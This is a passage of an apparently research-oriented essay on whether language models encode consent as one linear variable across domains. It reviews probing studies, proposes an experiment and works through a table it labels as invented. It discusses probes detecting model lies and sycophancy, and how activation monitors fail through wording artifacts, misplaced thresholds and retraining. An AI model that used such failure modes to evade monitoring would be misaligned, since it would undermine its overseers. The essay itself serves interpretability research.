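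These studies seem to reach different results partly because they measure different things. Some test whether a written statement is true, while others test whether a model's own answer is correct, which also depends on what the model knows and how confident it is. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple factual statements did better on the MMLU questions than probes trained on MMLU itself. Judging whether a character in a text consented seems closer to judging a written statement, which is a reason to expect somewhat better transfer.

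Azizian and colleagues describe the directions for different tasks as nearly orthogonal because most of their cosines were below 0.5. But a cosine of 0.5 leaves room for a substantial common part. The ordinary cosine can also be misleading because it counts thousands of dimensions along which the activations hardly vary. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* instead uses

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

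where a and b are the directions of two probes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which gives more weight to dimensions along which they vary a lot. This measure accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine.

The paper also erased the information that predicted one type of truth and trained new probes on what was left. The new probes still worked on their own domains and on some others but failed on the rest. Much of the truth information therefore seems to be shared within groups of domains, and the paper's estimate gives most weight to parts that three to six domains share. Consent could have a similar structure, with a permission variable that covers surgery, sex and personal data but not contracts.

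### When a probe transfers for the wrong reason

A probe can transfer perfectly without having found the intended variable. In *Rift* (2026), a probe that learned to detect a small model's lies about geography also detected its lies about science and history without error. But each domain had only 12 facts, and the paper leaves tests with other prompt formats to future work. The probe may have detected something in the prompts used to elicit the lies, rather than the lies themselves.

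*Rule vs.Consequence* (2026) shows how much a probe's accuracy can depend on wording. Its probe distinguished moral questions framed around rules from those framed around consequences. In three of four tests, the probe scored at least 0.90 on questions from a source not used in training. On questions rewritten to remove the usual phrases, its accuracy fell to 0.594. Two classifiers that used only word frequencies fell from perfect scores on the original questions to 0.500 and 0.438 on the rewritten ones. A simple keyword list scored 0.750, better than the probe.

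*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) recommends calculating a "transfer floor" by training a classifier on the words of one dataset, without access to the model's activations, and testing it unchanged on another. For truth, this floor is close to chance on most of the datasets, so wording alone doesn't explain most of the earlier successes. But a classifier trained on statements of the form "X is larger than Y" got every "smaller than" statement wrong, so wording can also produce results far below chance.

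Transfer can also fail because a probe's threshold doesn't suit the new texts, which has little to do with what the model represents. A linear probe calculates w·h + b, where h is the model's activation, w is the probe's direction and b sets the threshold. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports that probes for authority and loyalty trained on plain statements classified stories about dilemmas with near-chance accuracy. Yet on pairs of texts, the probes' directions ranked more than 90 per cent correctly, so only the thresholds had failed to transfer. A consent probe trained on formal hospital documents might similarly classify every casual "sure, go ahead" as invalid, even if it scores valid replies higher than invalid ones.

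The greatest risk for a consent probe is that it tracks good and bad conduct in general. Liga and colleagues wrote pairs of short phrases differing by only one to three words, such as "Comforting a crying child" and "Mocking a crying child". Some pairs differed in a moral standard (consent was one of several), and others in prudence, manners, taste or quality of evidence. After five annotators checked the pairs, 227 remained. In each of 14 models, the team had already located ten attention heads that affected moral answers. The team copied each head's output for the better phrase into the model's processing of the worse one and measured how the model's verdict changed.

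The ten heads accounted for about the same share of the total effect in moral pairs as in the other pairs that judged conduct. The ratio was 1.00 when the prompt contained "morally" and 0.90 when it didn't. Removing these heads reduced the models' preference for the better phrase by a fifth to a quarter, whether the issue was cruelty or etiquette. A single direction also shifted every kind of verdict in all 14 models.

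The models did represent which standard applied. In seven of eight models, interfering with that information reduced the preference for the better moral phrase by 2 to 11 per cent, and had less or no effect on other pairs. Most of the verdict nevertheless came from components that the different standards shared. If a direction from surgery changed a model's answers about sex and cookies, it might simply be making the model judge everything more favourably. (Yu and colleagues' steering by moral foundation can't rule this out for consent, because each of their vectors came from a mixture of settings.)

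Moral content may also be hard to find with a linear probe. In *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026), the best linear probe accounted for only 26 per cent of the variance in how people sorted texts into ten moral categories. Vices were generally easier to detect than virtues, so a consent probe may be better at detecting violations than proper consent.

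### The decisive experiment

The experiment needs pairs of texts in which a small change makes consent valid or invalid. The reasons for invalidity should differ too. If a threat were always the reason, a probe for threats would transfer to every domain. These pairs use four different reasons:

| Domain | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery | "Before the sedative took effect, she agreed to the operation." | "After the sedative took effect, she agreed to the operation." |
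| Sex | "He had threatened to reveal his brother's secret when she agreed to sleep with him." | "He had threatened to reveal her secret when she agreed to sleep with him." |
| Contract | "The seller offered her a camera. She signed, and the contract was for a camera." | "The seller offered her a camera. She signed, and the contract was for a bicycle." |
| Personal data | "She ticked the box that allowed advertising cookies." | "The website ticked the box that allowed advertising cookies." |

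Each reason should appear in every domain, so that researchers can tell whether transfer fails between domains or between reasons. With 100 pairs of texts for each of the 16 combinations of reason and domain, each domain would have 800 texts, and an accuracy around 80 per cent would have a random error of about 1.4 percentage points.

The labels should come from cases that lawyers and laypeople agree on. Lies such as the one about insurance belong in a separate test, which would show whether a model's variable is closer to the law or to the judgments that Sommers measured.

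Several controls are necessary:

- Topic: every domain should include refusals, such as "She never consented to the operation", and texts that mention consent without anyone giving or refusing it.
- Wording: half of the texts should avoid the word "consent", and a classifier that has access only to the words should provide the transfer floor.
- Good and bad conduct: in some texts, a surgeon should rightly save an unconscious patient who cannot consent. In others, a patient should validly consent to an operation that the surgeon then performs carelessly. A consent variable should be low in the first case and high in the second.

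Researchers would train a probe at the final full stop in one domain, choose the layer using that domain alone, and test the probe on the other three. They should report both its accuracy and how often it ranks pairs correctly, to detect a misplaced threshold. They could also try a probe with fewer dimensions. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) reports that probes transferred better when they used only the main dimensions along which a model's possible roles differ.

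To find out whether the model uses the direction, they would add it to the activations and ask "Did she validly consent?" The result could be expressed as

T(i → j) = (effect of domain i's direction in domain j) / (effect of domain j's own direction in domain j)

A value near 1 means that a direction taken from another domain works as well as the domain's own. The same steering should not change the model's judgments about rudeness and careless work.

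Patching the whole activation from a surgery text into a cookie text would also bring in hospitals and knives. It would be better to copy only the position along the probe's direction u:

h′ = h + (uᵀh_source − uᵀh) · u

If the source is a valid surgery case and the target an invalid cookie case, the single-variable view predicts that the model will now treat the cookie consent as valid. The three views make different predictions for the other tests as well:

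| Test | Single-variable view | Family view | Context-function view |
|---|---|---|---|
| New reason, same domain | Accuracy stays high | Accuracy stays high | Accuracy falls as cases become less similar |
| New domain, same reason | Accuracy stays high | Accuracy falls sharply unless the two directions overlap | Accuracy depends on similarity, not on domain boundaries |
| Steering in a new domain | T close to 1 | T well below 1 | T varies from case to case |
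| Patching along one direction | Changes the answer in every domain | Changes it mainly in the source domain | Changes it only in similar cases |
| New kind of permission, such as voice cloning | The existing variable works | An existing variable or a mixture of them works | Often requires something new |

### An invented result

Suppose the probes produced these accuracies. All the numbers are invented, and guessing would give 50 per cent.

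| Trained on | Surgery | Sex | Contract | Personal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 96 | 84 | 58 | 81 |
| Sex | 85 | 95 | 55 | 76 |
| Contract | 60 | 57 | 94 | 66 |
| Personal data | 80 | 74 | 68 | 93 |

The average is 94.5 per cent within a domain and 70.3 per cent between domains. The share of the above-chance accuracy that carries over is therefore

(70.3 − 50) / (94.5 − 50) ≈ 0.46

Transfer averages 80 per cent among surgery, sex and personal data, but about 61 per cent between contract and those three, so it would be a mistake to conclude that consent is "46 per cent shared". If the transfer floor were 62 per cent for the first group and 59 per cent for the second, wording would explain nearly all of the transfer to and from contract but leave 18 points unexplained among the other three. The best guess would then be that the model has one variable for permission and another for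 entering into a contract.

The accuracies also indicate how much the directions overlap. Suppose that valid and invalid texts are equally far apart in every domain, that the activations vary equally in all directions, and that each threshold is in the right place. A probe whose direction has cosine ρ with the correct one then has an accuracy of Φ(1.6 · ρ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and 1.6 is the value that gives 94.5 per cent at ρ = 1:

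| Cosine ρ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 63% | 79% | 90% | 94.5% |

An accuracy of 80 per cent therefore corresponds to a cosine of about 0.5. Any two domains in the hypothetical model with a common part c have the same cosine, so steering and patching would be needed to determine whether the model uses one common variable or several.

### Consequences for monitoring and editing

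If both probing and steering transferred to all four domains, a developer could train a monitor where labelled examples are plentiful, perhaps on medical records, and use it in the other domains after adjusting the threshold. A single edit could also change how the model treats consent in every domain. This would be convenient but risky, because an edit that made the model treat every withdrawal of consent as valid would also make it treat binding contracts as if people could leave them at will.

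If probes transferred but steering did not, one monitor could cover several domains, but editing would need a separate direction for each domain. The evidence on truth fits this pattern, though the effects were small. One advantage of separate edits is that a correction to contractual consent might leave medical consent unchanged. In GPT-2, removing neurons selective for one sense of a word mainly affected that sense.

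If real results matched the invented table, a developer would need one monitor for permissions and another for contracts. Even 80 per cent accuracy would be too low for most purposes. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 consents are invalid and that a monitor correctly classifies 80 per cent of both the valid and the invalid ones. It would catch 80 invalid consents but also flag 1,980 valid ones, so about 96 per cent of its alarms would be false. The developer could use it to select cases for a closer check, but not to block actions automatically.

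If nothing transferred, the developer would need labelled examples from every domain, and a new use such as voice cloning would have no working monitor until somebody collected examples of it. The old monitor would still score each voice-cloning request, but nothing would indicate that the scores were meaningless. If accuracy instead depended on how similar a case was to the training examples, even separate monitors for the four domains would be unreliable on unfamiliar cases, and people would have to review those.

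A working monitor can also fail after further training. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, probes trained on other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. So a developer who trained a model to be more agreeable would have to test the consent monitor again in every domain.

The developer also has to decide which notion of consent the monitor should enforce. If the model's variable matched the judgments of most people in Sommers's study, a patient whose surgeon had lied about the cost would count as having consented. Even a monitor that worked perfectly in all four domains would let the operation go ahead if it were based on that variable.
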